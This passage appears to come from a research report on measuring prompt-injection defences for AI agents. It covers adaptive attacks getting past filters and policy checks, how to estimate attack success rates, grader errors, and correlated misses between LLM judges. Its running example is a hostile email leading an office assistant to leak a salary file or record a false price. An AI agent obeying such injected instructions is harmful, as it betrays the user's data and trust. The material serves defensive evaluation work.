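| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
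| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Language model that removes injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against a policy | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Plans the tool calls; a model judges departures from the plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | Separates planning from reading and tracks data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that come from untrusted text | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

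PIGuard had a lower attack success rate than Progent under the fixed attack (0.0% against 8.2%) but a higher one under the adaptive attack (28.0% against 7.7%). An employer who relied on the fixed attack would have picked the weaker defence, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks would also have been about 19 percentage points lower than with Progent.

In several rows, the adaptive figure is lower than the fixed one because AutoDojo must return newly written text even when a known attack works better. A real attacker would use whichever attack did more damage, so the higher figure in each row is the safer estimate, which for Progent is 8.2%.

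PIGuard's 28.0% is also the most extreme result in the study, and it came from GPT-4o-mini, an old model that is rather easy to fool. On the other four models, the adaptive attack raised the success rate against PIGuard from zero to between 0.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 10.5% (DeepSeek-v4-Flash). Haiku barely needed the filter, since the adaptive attack succeeded only 1.8% of the time without it. Ma and colleagues also tested a stronger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The adaptive attack succeeded 8.2% of the time despite PIGuard, and the filter cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. They ran each evaluation only once and advise against reading anything into small differences.

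### Why loosely specified tasks are more exposed

A user can leave more or less of a decision to the documents that the agent reads. Ma and colleagues sorted their user tasks into three groups on this basis. The office manager's requests might look like this:

| What the user specifies | Example | ASR with PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| The action and all its details | "Tell Dana the office is closed on Monday" | 17.3% |
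| The action, but not all its details | "Put the caterer's new price in the budget sheet" | 31.1% |
| Neither | "Do whatever the caterer's mail asks" | 54.2% |

If the office manager has already said what to do, an instruction in the mail is out of place, and both the model and the filter have a chance of detecting it. But if the request is to do whatever the mail asks, the mail is supposed to contain instructions, so a filter that looks for text resembling instructions is much less able to pick out a hostile one. The pattern was present even when the attack was not adapted. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 43.3%, 63.9% and 87.5% of the time on the three groups.

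Progent, DRIFT and ROPE did not show the same pattern, and attack success rates against them stayed at or below 11% in every group. When a request names no action, Progent and DRIFT often permit only read-only tools, so a hostile instruction to send or pay fails however the attacker words it. This may also block a payment the user wanted.

The evidence for the loosest group is limited, as it contains only four user tasks and 24 attack cases. One of the AgentDyn task sets, which covers everyday errands, did not show the pattern. Still, the choice of tasks can change the overall figure. PIGuard's 28.0% comes from a test in which most cases fell in the middle group. Weighting the groups equally would have given about 34%. The employer should therefore test its tiers on the kinds of requests its own staff make.

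### How much knowledge and budget matter

AutoDojo responds fairly well to the objection that these tests assume unrealistic attackers. With little effort, an attacker with no inside information still got past several defences that had looked strong. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate reached 26.0% after two rounds of writing, and doubling the usual six rounds to twelve raised it only from 28.0% to 30.8%.

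Access to a model's internals may not give an attacker much of an advantage. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compares a gradient attack, which needs that access, with a search that only queries the agent. The search did better, according to Ma and colleagues' summary of the result.

The attacker's skill matters more than these budgets suggest. When Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive attacks the same number of trials, the best had an 18.1% success rate against PIGuard, compared with 28.0% for AutoDojo. In *MetaPI* (2026), a GPT model used as the attacker had a success rate of only 29% because its safety training led it to refuse to write the attacks. A company that tests its own agent with such a model could easily mistake those refusals for a strong defence.

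Evidence is mixed on whether knowing the defence helps an attacker. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants read the source code of three defences, including MELON and DRIFT, and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. But when Ma and colleagues told their attacker why each attempt had failed and gave it PIGuard's internal scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker concentrated on getting past the filter, and its texts became less effective at steering the agent.

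That failure is a reason to attack the whole configuration. A hostile mail has to get past the filter and also make the model act on it. Testing the filter alone counts mails that would never have affected the agent, and testing the model alone counts mails that the filter would have stopped. By running the complete agent, the employer can see whether the same mail gets past the filter and affects the model.

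The complaint about reproducibility is harder to settle. Ma and colleagues say that the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* often had a human in the loop, but that paper describes its search as running without human guidance and reports the competition separately. Its practice-based attack is hard for outsiders to reproduce, because it used a private model with no safety training. AutoDojo's code is public, and its attacker can run again whenever someone changes a profile. AutoDojo also doesn't depend heavily on one company's model, since two DeepSeek models wrote attacks against PIGuard nearly as well as Gemini did, at 24.9% and 26.2%.

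However, the automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* failed on 31% of the scenarios that people beat. A low score from an automated attacker could therefore mean that the profile is strong, or that the attacker missed an attack that works. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Defences that enforce rules

The most serious challenge to the testers' case comes from defences whose rules do not depend on recognising an attack. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and other designs that plan the agent's actions before it reads untrusted data, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Layer analysis predicts these failures, so the employer can infer little about a defence of this type from the twelve that were broken.

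AutoDojo did include such designs, and they resisted attack better than the filters. Across the five models on AgentDojo, the adaptive attack success rate never exceeded 1.8% for CaMeL or 7.7% for Progent. ROPE also did well, though it shares several authors with AutoDojo. DRIFT, which relies partly on a model's judgement, was a little less resistant. The attack success rate against it at least doubled on all five models, but from a low base.

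*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent separately on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Over three runs, the fixed attack succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence and 4.2% with Progent. An attack written specifically to mislead the model that drafts Progent's policies succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues warn that this attack may have been weak, since trying to mislead the policy model probably made the text less persuasive to the agent. They work for a company that builds its security products on this kind of defence.

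These low rates come with losses in utility that only a test would reveal. CaMeL cut GPT-4o-mini's benign utility on AgentDojo from 66.7% to 26.3%. Progent reduced utility much less there, but on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks it cut the share that GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 6.7%, and the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed from 36.7% to 1.7%.

The attacks on Progent may not have been the strongest available either. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed them against a version that used a different model to write policies from the one in the final test, so an attacker who could practise on the real configuration might do better. Narisetty and colleagues have yet to test attacks that use only actions the policy already permits, and they name this as their next experiment. The false price in the caterer's mail is an attack of this kind.

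## The case for questioning the attack success rate

Some researchers who study measurement accept that attacking a complete configuration produces real information, but doubt many of the comparisons that people draw from the percentages. Suppose the employer's testers report an attack success rate of 6% for tier two and 2% for tier three. These figures would not establish that tier three is three times as safe if the testers allowed ten attempts at each tier-two scenario and only one at each tier-three scenario, or if their grader made more mistakes on one tier than on the other.

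### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this view. Its main example is jailbreaking, but the argument also applies to prompt injection. Chouldechova and colleagues liken an attack success rate to the survival rate in a drug trial, which doctors use to estimate how future patients would fare. It would be a mistake to compare three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another, because the two figures estimate different things, and enrolling more patients would not help. They find that published red-teaming studies often make comparisons of this kind.

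On their account, a success rate is an estimate of a probability, and testers have to define that probability before they can estimate it. The definition, which they call a probabilistic threat model, has three parts. For the office assistant, they might be:

- success criteria *s*: the salary file reaches someone outside the company, or the budget sheet ends up with a false price;
- a distribution of goals *D*: how often attackers pursue each of these aims;
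- conditions *C*: what the attacker knows and controls, and how many attempts it gets.

The quantity to estimate is then

α = the probability that an attacker working under *C* achieves a goal drawn at random from *D*, according to *s*

The choice of *D* can change the results a great deal, even when the assistant stays the same. Suppose attempts to steal the salary file succeed 2% of the time against tier two and never against tier three, while attempts to plant a false price succeed 10% of the time against both. If theft attempts make up nine-tenths of the test set, the overall rates are 2.8% and 1.0%, and tier three seems to prevent almost two-thirds of successful attacks. If they make up half the set, the rates are 6% and 5%, and tier three seems to prevent only a sixth.

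Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison, and a bigger sample guarantees neither. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the two probabilities. Measurement validity means that each test estimates the probability it is meant to estimate.

Using the same procedure twice does not guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer adds a public benchmark to a model's training data between two tests, the second score is not comparable to the first. A valid comparison also does not require identical procedures. Measuring toxic speech in Canada, for example, requires different tools for English and French but a common definition of toxic speech. Similarly, adaptive tests that use different attack texts can still produce comparable results if the goals, the success criteria and the attacker's budget are the same.

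### Three forms of the rate

Testers often attack each scenario several times and can turn the results into a percentage in several ways. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that one attempt succeeds in scenario *i*, and suppose attempts are independent.

| Form of the rate | What it means | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | How often a single attempt works, averaged over scenarios | mean of *p*ᵢ |
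| Success within *k* attempts | The share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts works | mean of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k* |
| Scenarios ever breached | The share of scenarios in which some attempt would eventually work | share with *p*ᵢ > 0 |

A published figure for scenarios "ever breached" can only count breaches within the number of attempts the testers made. The formula for *k* attempts also assumes that attempts are independent. If an attacker learns from each failure, the formula no longer holds, and testers have to measure the rate directly.

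Studies call all three of these the attack success rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how misleading this can be. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for their jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one, GCG. For each harmful request, GCG took 500 steps to refine a string of characters to add to it, and the researchers then sampled one answer. Generation Exploitation left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. It sampled eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and an automatic scorer chose the most promising one for grading.

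The 0.89 is therefore close to the rate of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, while the 0.31 is the success rate for a single attempt. A request that works only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but we can't conclude that from these two numbers.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment on Llama 2 chat models, using the same 100 requests and sampling 49 answers at each setting. The success rate per attempt stayed at about 0.2 across almost all settings, but the rate within 49 attempts rose with temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. At higher temperatures, some requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, while many others worked less often, so the average hardly changed. However, more requests had some chance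 of success, and even when that chance was small, 49 attempts were often enough to produce at least one success.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much an attacker can achieve through repetition alone. In 2024, Junjie Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 attempts per request, but their baseline gave the plain request only one attempt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 0.31, the best method scored 0.88, and most scored below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave each plain request 50 attempts at a high temperature, the success rate was 0.83. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent power could have come from the number of attempts.

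The same caution applies to adaptive attacks on agents. A fair baseline for an automated attacker with 64 attempts would be to send the fixed text 64 times.

### Why the average hides the spread

Suppose two profiles both have an attack success rate of 2% per attempt. In one, every scenario has a 2% chance of being breached on each attempt. In the other, a tenth of the scenarios have a 20% chance and the rest can't be breached.

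| Independent attempts per scenario | Breached if every scenario is at 2% | Breached if a tenth are at 20% and the rest at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

A thief who can send a hundred mails would almost certainly prefer to face the profile with the even 2%, because the other profile can never be breached in more than 10% of scenarios, however many mails the thief sends. The employer could also remedy that other profile differently, by finding and fixing whatever the vulnerable tenth of scenarios have in common, perhaps a tool that no layer checks.

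The spread can even reverse a ranking. If each attempt against the vulnerable tenth of scenarios had a 30% chance of success, the uneven profile would have a success rate of 3% per attempt and would look worse than the even profile at 2%. After four attempts per scenario, though, attacks would have succeeded in 7.6% of scenarios under the uneven profile and 7.8% under the even one, and the gap would widen with more attempts. Which profile is safer depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, so the employer has to choose a number of attempts before comparing the profiles.

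System cards, the reports that AI developers publish with new models, show that real scenarios vary widely in vulnerability. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, covers attacks on an agent that operates a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. About a fifth of the scenarios therefore withstood all 200 attempts. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, attacks would have succeeded in about 98% of scenarios within 20 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

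With safeguards on, the attack success rate at 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages match 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14. Larger tests could also produce them, but if there were only 14 scenarios, the measured benefit of the safeguards is a difference of three scenarios.

Extrapolating from the success rate of a single attempt can greatly overestimate the rate over many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an older model's results on a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If all scenarios were equally easy to attack and attempts were independent, the one-attempt rate would imply 38% within ten, which is fairly close, and 99% within a hundred, which is far too high.

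Newer models do much better. The Decoder reports Gray Swan attack success rates after 15 attempts of 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as the company's most robust yet on the external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Opus 4.8's rate is slightly higher than Opus 4.5's 4.7%, but it was measured after 15 attempts rather than one, so it doesn't show that the newer model is weaker.

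### What zero successes show

Some tests now end without a single successful attack. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 240 runs with no successes, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 1.2%. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a success. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 1.5%.) Seeing no successes in 240 runs is therefore good evidence against a success rate of 5%, but the testers could easily have missed an attack that works once in 200 tries.

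The bound on the success rate depends on which trials count as independent. When Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code in auto mode, all 720 attack runs failed, but they came from 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. For those particular scenarios, the bound on the average success rate per attempt is 0.4%. For the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed within ten attempts, there are only 72 observations, so the bound is 4.1%. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Treating these as a random sample of browser attacks gives a bound of 2.3%, but test designers rarely choose scenarios at random.

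Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction for repeated or similar trials. If each group contains *m* trials, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, then

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With ten runs per scenario, the 720 runs carry about as much information as 379 independent runs if ρ = 0.1, and as much as 72 if ρ = 1. Kaur treats this calculation as a rough guide and recommends calculating the final bound with a statistical model that accounts for how runs are grouped by scenario.

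### What a test can prove

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, agrees with Chouldechova and colleagues about comparisons, but rejects the conclusion some people draw that safety tests are nearly worthless. On Kaur's view, a test can support some claims and not others, and testers can often work out which before they start. To support a claim about real use, a test has to meet three conditions:

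- Statistical sufficiency: the sample is large enough to separate a real difference from chance.
- Distributional validity: the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use.
- Structural generalisation: good results extend beyond the particular wordings in the test.

Most of the mathematics concerns sample size. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the rate of harmful results is *p* or that it is some fraction *r* of *p*. A clean test of *n* independent trials multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

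Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^*n*

A Λ close to 1 means the clean test hardly changes the odds. The table gives the number of clean trials needed to meet two standards, assuming *r* is one half.

| Higher rate *p* | Trials for a less than 5% chance of a clean result if the rate is *p* | Trials to cut the odds of *p* against *p*/2 tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |

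The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the rate. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most a tester could realistically run. Even a clean test of that size would not halve the odds if the rate is below about 0.0014%. For harms that rare, Kaur advises relying on other kinds of evidence. For the office assistant, this might be the address rule, which does not depend on a sample.

Kaur also compares a clean test with a test that finds one failure, and concludes that the clean test is the stronger evidence when the suspected rate is above 0.13%, for 520 trials. The finding is correct but easy to misread, because both results can count in the system's favour. If the suspected rate is 1%, a clean test cuts the odds of that rate about 14-fold, but a single failure also cuts them about sevenfold, because a rate of 1% would have produced about five failures. A single failure counts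 against the system only when the suspected rate is below about 0.27%. The clean test is therefore the stronger of two opposing results only when the suspected rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

#### Adaptive attackers

The same formula applies to adaptive attackers if testers count trials correctly. Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred emails, each revised based on the last, as one trial. Another trial means starting again with a different tester or random seed and carrying nothing over.

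The value of a campaign then depends on how well it separates weak profiles from acceptable ones. If a campaign would beat an unacceptably weak profile 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, one failure cuts the odds that the profile is weak by a factor of nine. If it would instead beat the acceptable profile 85% of the time, a failure cuts those odds by only a third. Kaur invented these rates for illustration, and an employer would struggle to estimate them, particularly the rate for an acceptable profile.

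The rate for a weak profile is easier to estimate, because the testers can run their attacker against something they know is vulnerable, such as tier one with an old model. Kaur calls this a positive control and says laboratories almost never report the result. The control would expose, for instance, an attacker model that scores badly because it refuses to write attacks.

#### The state of current practice

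Kaur applied these formulas to eight public evaluation suites containing between 250 and 2,100 items. Most of them test how chat models respond to harmful requests, and none is a prompt-injection benchmark for agents. Seven have the 299 items needed at a rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. Detecting an improvement is harder. If one model had a harm rate of 1% and another 0.5%, the suites would have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the difference. Comparisons between security profiles need large samples for the same reason.

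Even with enough items, a test suite would not necessarily be representative. Kaur compared two of the suites with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the prompts could still be close to what real attackers write. There is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

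Kaur also looked at nine reports published by AI developers. Only one result in them included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none included enough information to correct for similar trials. The newest report dates from May 2025, so the audit may not describe current practice.

Even the one exact result is ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts drew a harmful response when five responses were sampled for each prompt, a rate of 1.2% within five attempts. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%, and the card does not include the figures needed to narrow that range.

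### How grader errors change the result

So far the argument has assumed that testers know which attacks succeeded. In practice a grader decides, and it can be wrong in two ways. It may miss a real success, or record a success where the attack failed. Let *t* be the share of real successes that the grader catches and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that testers should expect to record (they call the grader a judge, but it plays no part in the defence):

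recorded rate = *t*α + *f*(1 − α)

In their example, attacks on two systems succeed exactly half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the recorded success rates are 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. This happens if the grader catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, and 90% and 30% respectively on the second. Reporting only that a grader is "80% accurate" is therefore not enough.

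The choice of grader can change which model appears safer. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested a jailbreak on two models and graded the answers in two ways. With a rule-based grader, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT grader, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

False positives distort the attack success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose the true rates are 2% for tier two and 0.5% for tier three, and the grader catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. The recorded rates would be 3.8% and 2.4%. Tier two's true rate is four times tier three's, but its recorded rate would be only about one and a half times as high. If every attack on a profile failed, its recorded rate would still be about 2%.

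Testers who know the two error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

α = (recorded rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

The correction is sensitive to small errors when success rates are low. If the testers believed that the grader wrongly flagged 1% of failed attacks as successes, but it actually flagged 2%, they would put tier three's success rate at 1.6% rather than 0.5%. The simplest remedy is usually for a person to check every recorded success, which is manageable when there are few.

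Checking the recorded successes doesn't reveal the ones the grader missed. If the grader catches only 70% of real successes, zero recorded successes in 240 runs puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 1.8% instead of 1.2%. To estimate how many successes the grader misses, someone has to read a sample of the apparent failures as well.

Grading is easier with agents in one respect, because a program can check whether the salary file left the company. But if the program reads the log of proposed tool calls, it will count messages that tier three's address rule then blocked, making tier three seem less effective than it is. If it checks only outgoing mail, it will miss salaries pasted into a shared sheet. Testers also have to decide how to count a run that stops to ask for human approval, and that choice affects the reported success rate.

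Established benchmarks have these problems too. *Gray Swan*, a page of notes on the security firm, reports that the firm and Anthropic found grading errors in a 19-scenario injection benchmark while testing Claude Mythos Preview, and corrected them before publishing the results.

A perfect grader would still give a misleading rate if the success criteria were poor. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities that Junjie Chu and colleagues had used. Under OpenAI's policy, complying would clearly break the rules for one request, be borderline for seven and be clearly allowed for two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Similarly, if the office assistant followed a hidden instruction to thank the caterer for the prices, that would show that it can be steered, but most employers would not count it as a breach.

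### Finding holes and estimating rates

Testers can reply that much of this is irrelevant. If a hostile email gets the salary file to the caterer through the summer party's mailing list, the employer has a vulnerability to fix, whether the email worked on the first attempt or the ninetieth and whether or not the other scenarios were representative. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and say their criticism does not apply to red teaming that serves as an "existence proof".

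Kaur calculates how much one confirmed attack should raise confidence that a hole is real. If the testers' checks would have probability ε of confirming a hole that did not exist, one confirmed attack multiplies the odds that the hole is real by 1/ε, or by 100 when ε is 1%. A long run of failed attacks barely lowers the odds that some rare attack exists.

But the methods that help testers find holes make their estimates of rates unreliable. A tester looking for holes should follow hunches, concentrate on whatever seems weak and drop an approach that isn't working. If testers spend a day on tier two and a week on tier three, they may well find more holes in tier three, partly because they spent longer on it. To estimate a rate, they have to fix the scenarios, the number of attempts and the success criteria in advance, and keep going after an attack succeeds.

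*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a commissioned test of auto mode found no successful attacks, but a researcher's targeted attack later succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample. Both results can be correct, because the commissioned test estimated how often a particular set of attacks would work, and the researcher found an attack outside that set. The 60–80% is the success rate of that one attack, not of attacks on auto mode in general, and the earlier zero does not prove that no attack works.

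A team can both develop attacks and measure how often they succeed if it keeps the two jobs separate. CAISI did this by measuring its new attacks on tasks that its red teamers had not used to develop them. But the 81% success rate it reported was for the best attack the red teamers had found against one model. To compare a second model fairly, CAISI would have needed to put the same effort into finding attacks against it.

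## Do defence layers fail independently?

The 2% estimate for tier two multiplies the mail filter's 20% miss rate by the judge's 10% miss rate, which assumes that the two fail independently. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) describes it as an open question whether an agent's layers fail independently enough to justify this calculation. Software engineers met the same problem with backup programs in the 1980s, and their explanation fits much of what researchers have since measured in agents.

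### Programs written separately

Some aircraft and railway systems run two or more programs that separate teams wrote to do the same job, in the hope that a mistake in one will not appear in the others. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

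Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on just over 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

The students had made the same mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this problem and said other experiments would have to show whether it held more widely.

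Programs written by AI coding agents also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Using different languages did not reliably reduce shared failures. Among pairs of programs in different languages that each failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same cases.

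The extra programs still reduced failures, though by less than the product rule predicted. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that in the original experiment, groups of three were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

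### Why hard cases link failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even when their authors have no contact at all. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a program picked at random fails on input *x*, so that θ measures how hard the input is. If two programs are picked independently, the probability that both fail on a random input is

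mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the joint failure rate given by the product rule. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard. In any realistic problem some inputs are harder than others, so the product rule underestimates how often both programs fail.

Suppose two LLM judges each miss 4% of harmful actions in an easy group and 70% in a hard group, and a tenth of all harmful actions are hard. Each judge misses 10.6% overall, so multiplying their miss rates predicts that both will miss 1.1% of harmful actions. But even if their misses are independent within each group, both will miss 0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.70² = 5.0%. Nearly all of these joint misses come from the hard group.

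Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that different methods produce. If θ_A and θ_B measure how hard each input is for methods A and B, then

joint failure rate = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than it would if the methods failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this in advance for a real system. But they expected the failures of different methods to overlap less than those of two uses of the same method, which is a reason to pair an LLM judge with a defence that works quite differently.

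### The correlation between two layers

For two particular layers and a fixed set of attacks, a tester can measure the overlap directly. If the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the attacks, then

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated with each attack marked 1 if a layer missed it and 0 if it didn't. When φ is zero, the product rule is exact. A positive φ means the layers tend to miss the same attacks, and a negative φ means each tends to catch what the other misses. Unlike Patil's formula for correlated failures, this formula is an identity, so it always holds for the attacks in the set.

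Even a moderate correlation can greatly increase the joint miss rate when the layers' individual miss rates are low. With φ at 0.3, tier two's filter and judge would together miss 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5.6% of attacks, nearly three times the employer's estimate. The largest possible φ for this pair is about 0.67, because layers with different miss rates can't miss exactly the same attacks. At that value, the joint miss rate is 10%, the same as for the judge alone.

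### Rules and judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured these overlaps for layers that check an agent's proposed actions. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions from three collections, including 560 that a defence should block. Yang assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and gave each layer only the proposed action to judge. The results therefore don't cover a pair like tier two's mail filter and judge, which receive different inputs.

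One layer was a set of 174 rules from AgentTrust, a security tool that Yang developed. Each rule searches the text of an action for a forbidden pattern. Unlike the office assistant's address rule, these fixed rules cannot guarantee that a forbidden action is blocked, because a dangerous command can pass if its wording matches no pattern. The other four layers were LLM judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

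| Pair | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint miss rate | Observed joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The product rule worked well for the rules and Opus but was wrong by a factor of almost five for the two judges, Haiku and Opus. Haiku missed 59 of the harmful actions, and Opus missed 29 of those 59. Opus therefore missed about 49% of the actions that Haiku missed, compared with 10.5% of harmful actions in general. The identity gives a φ of about 0.43 for the two judges and a very slightly negative φ for the rules and Opus.

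All six pairs of judges had a statistically significant positive correlation, but none of the four pairs that combined rules with a judge did.

This is weaker than showing that rules and judges fail independently. Yang also tried to show independence, using a test whose limits were fixed before collecting new verdicts from the Claude models, but none of the four pairs passed. There were too few joint misses to rule out a moderate correlation. Meeting a looser limit would not have shown independence, because a pair of clearly correlated judges also met it.

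### Counting equivalent layers

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", meaning how many independent layers of typical quality would let through the same share of attacks. The formula is

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate)

The geometric mean of two miss rates is the square root of their product. Haiku and Opus both miss 10.5%, so their geometric mean is also 10.5%, and the result is

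ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25 ≈ 1.3

Adding a second judge was equivalent to adding about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and Opus, the same calculation gives 2.06 layers in total. Because this is above two, their failures overlapped slightly less than chance would predict.

This number has a floor, the value it takes when every other layer also misses everything the best layer misses. The floor is 1 when all the miss rates are equal and rises as they move apart, so a score is hard to interpret without it. One layer Yang tried, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Paired with a judge, it scored a high 1.91 to 1.97, but complete overlap would already have given 1.83 to 1.88.

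In the next table, an action counts as missed unless a layer blocked it outright. This is stricter than the scoring for the rates above, which also counts an action as caught if a layer passed it to a person.

| Stack | Actions every layer missed | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 (9.5%) | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 (6.3%) | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 (5.7%) | 1.44 | 1.17 |
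| All four judges | 19 (3.4%) | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 (2.5%) | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 (1.3%) | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 (0.4%) | 2.77 | 1.14 |

On this scoring, the rules combined with any one judge let through fewer harmful actions than all four judges together. The score in the last row is based on only two joint misses, so it could easily have been much higher or lower.

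The pattern of overlap changed less than the miss rates. When Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with different model versions, Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21 under the milder scoring, but pairs of judges still overlapped heavily and the rules still did not overlap noticeably with any judge. An analyst who takes a judge's miss rate from a published test could therefore be far off, even if the model has nearly the same name.

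### Judges from different vendors

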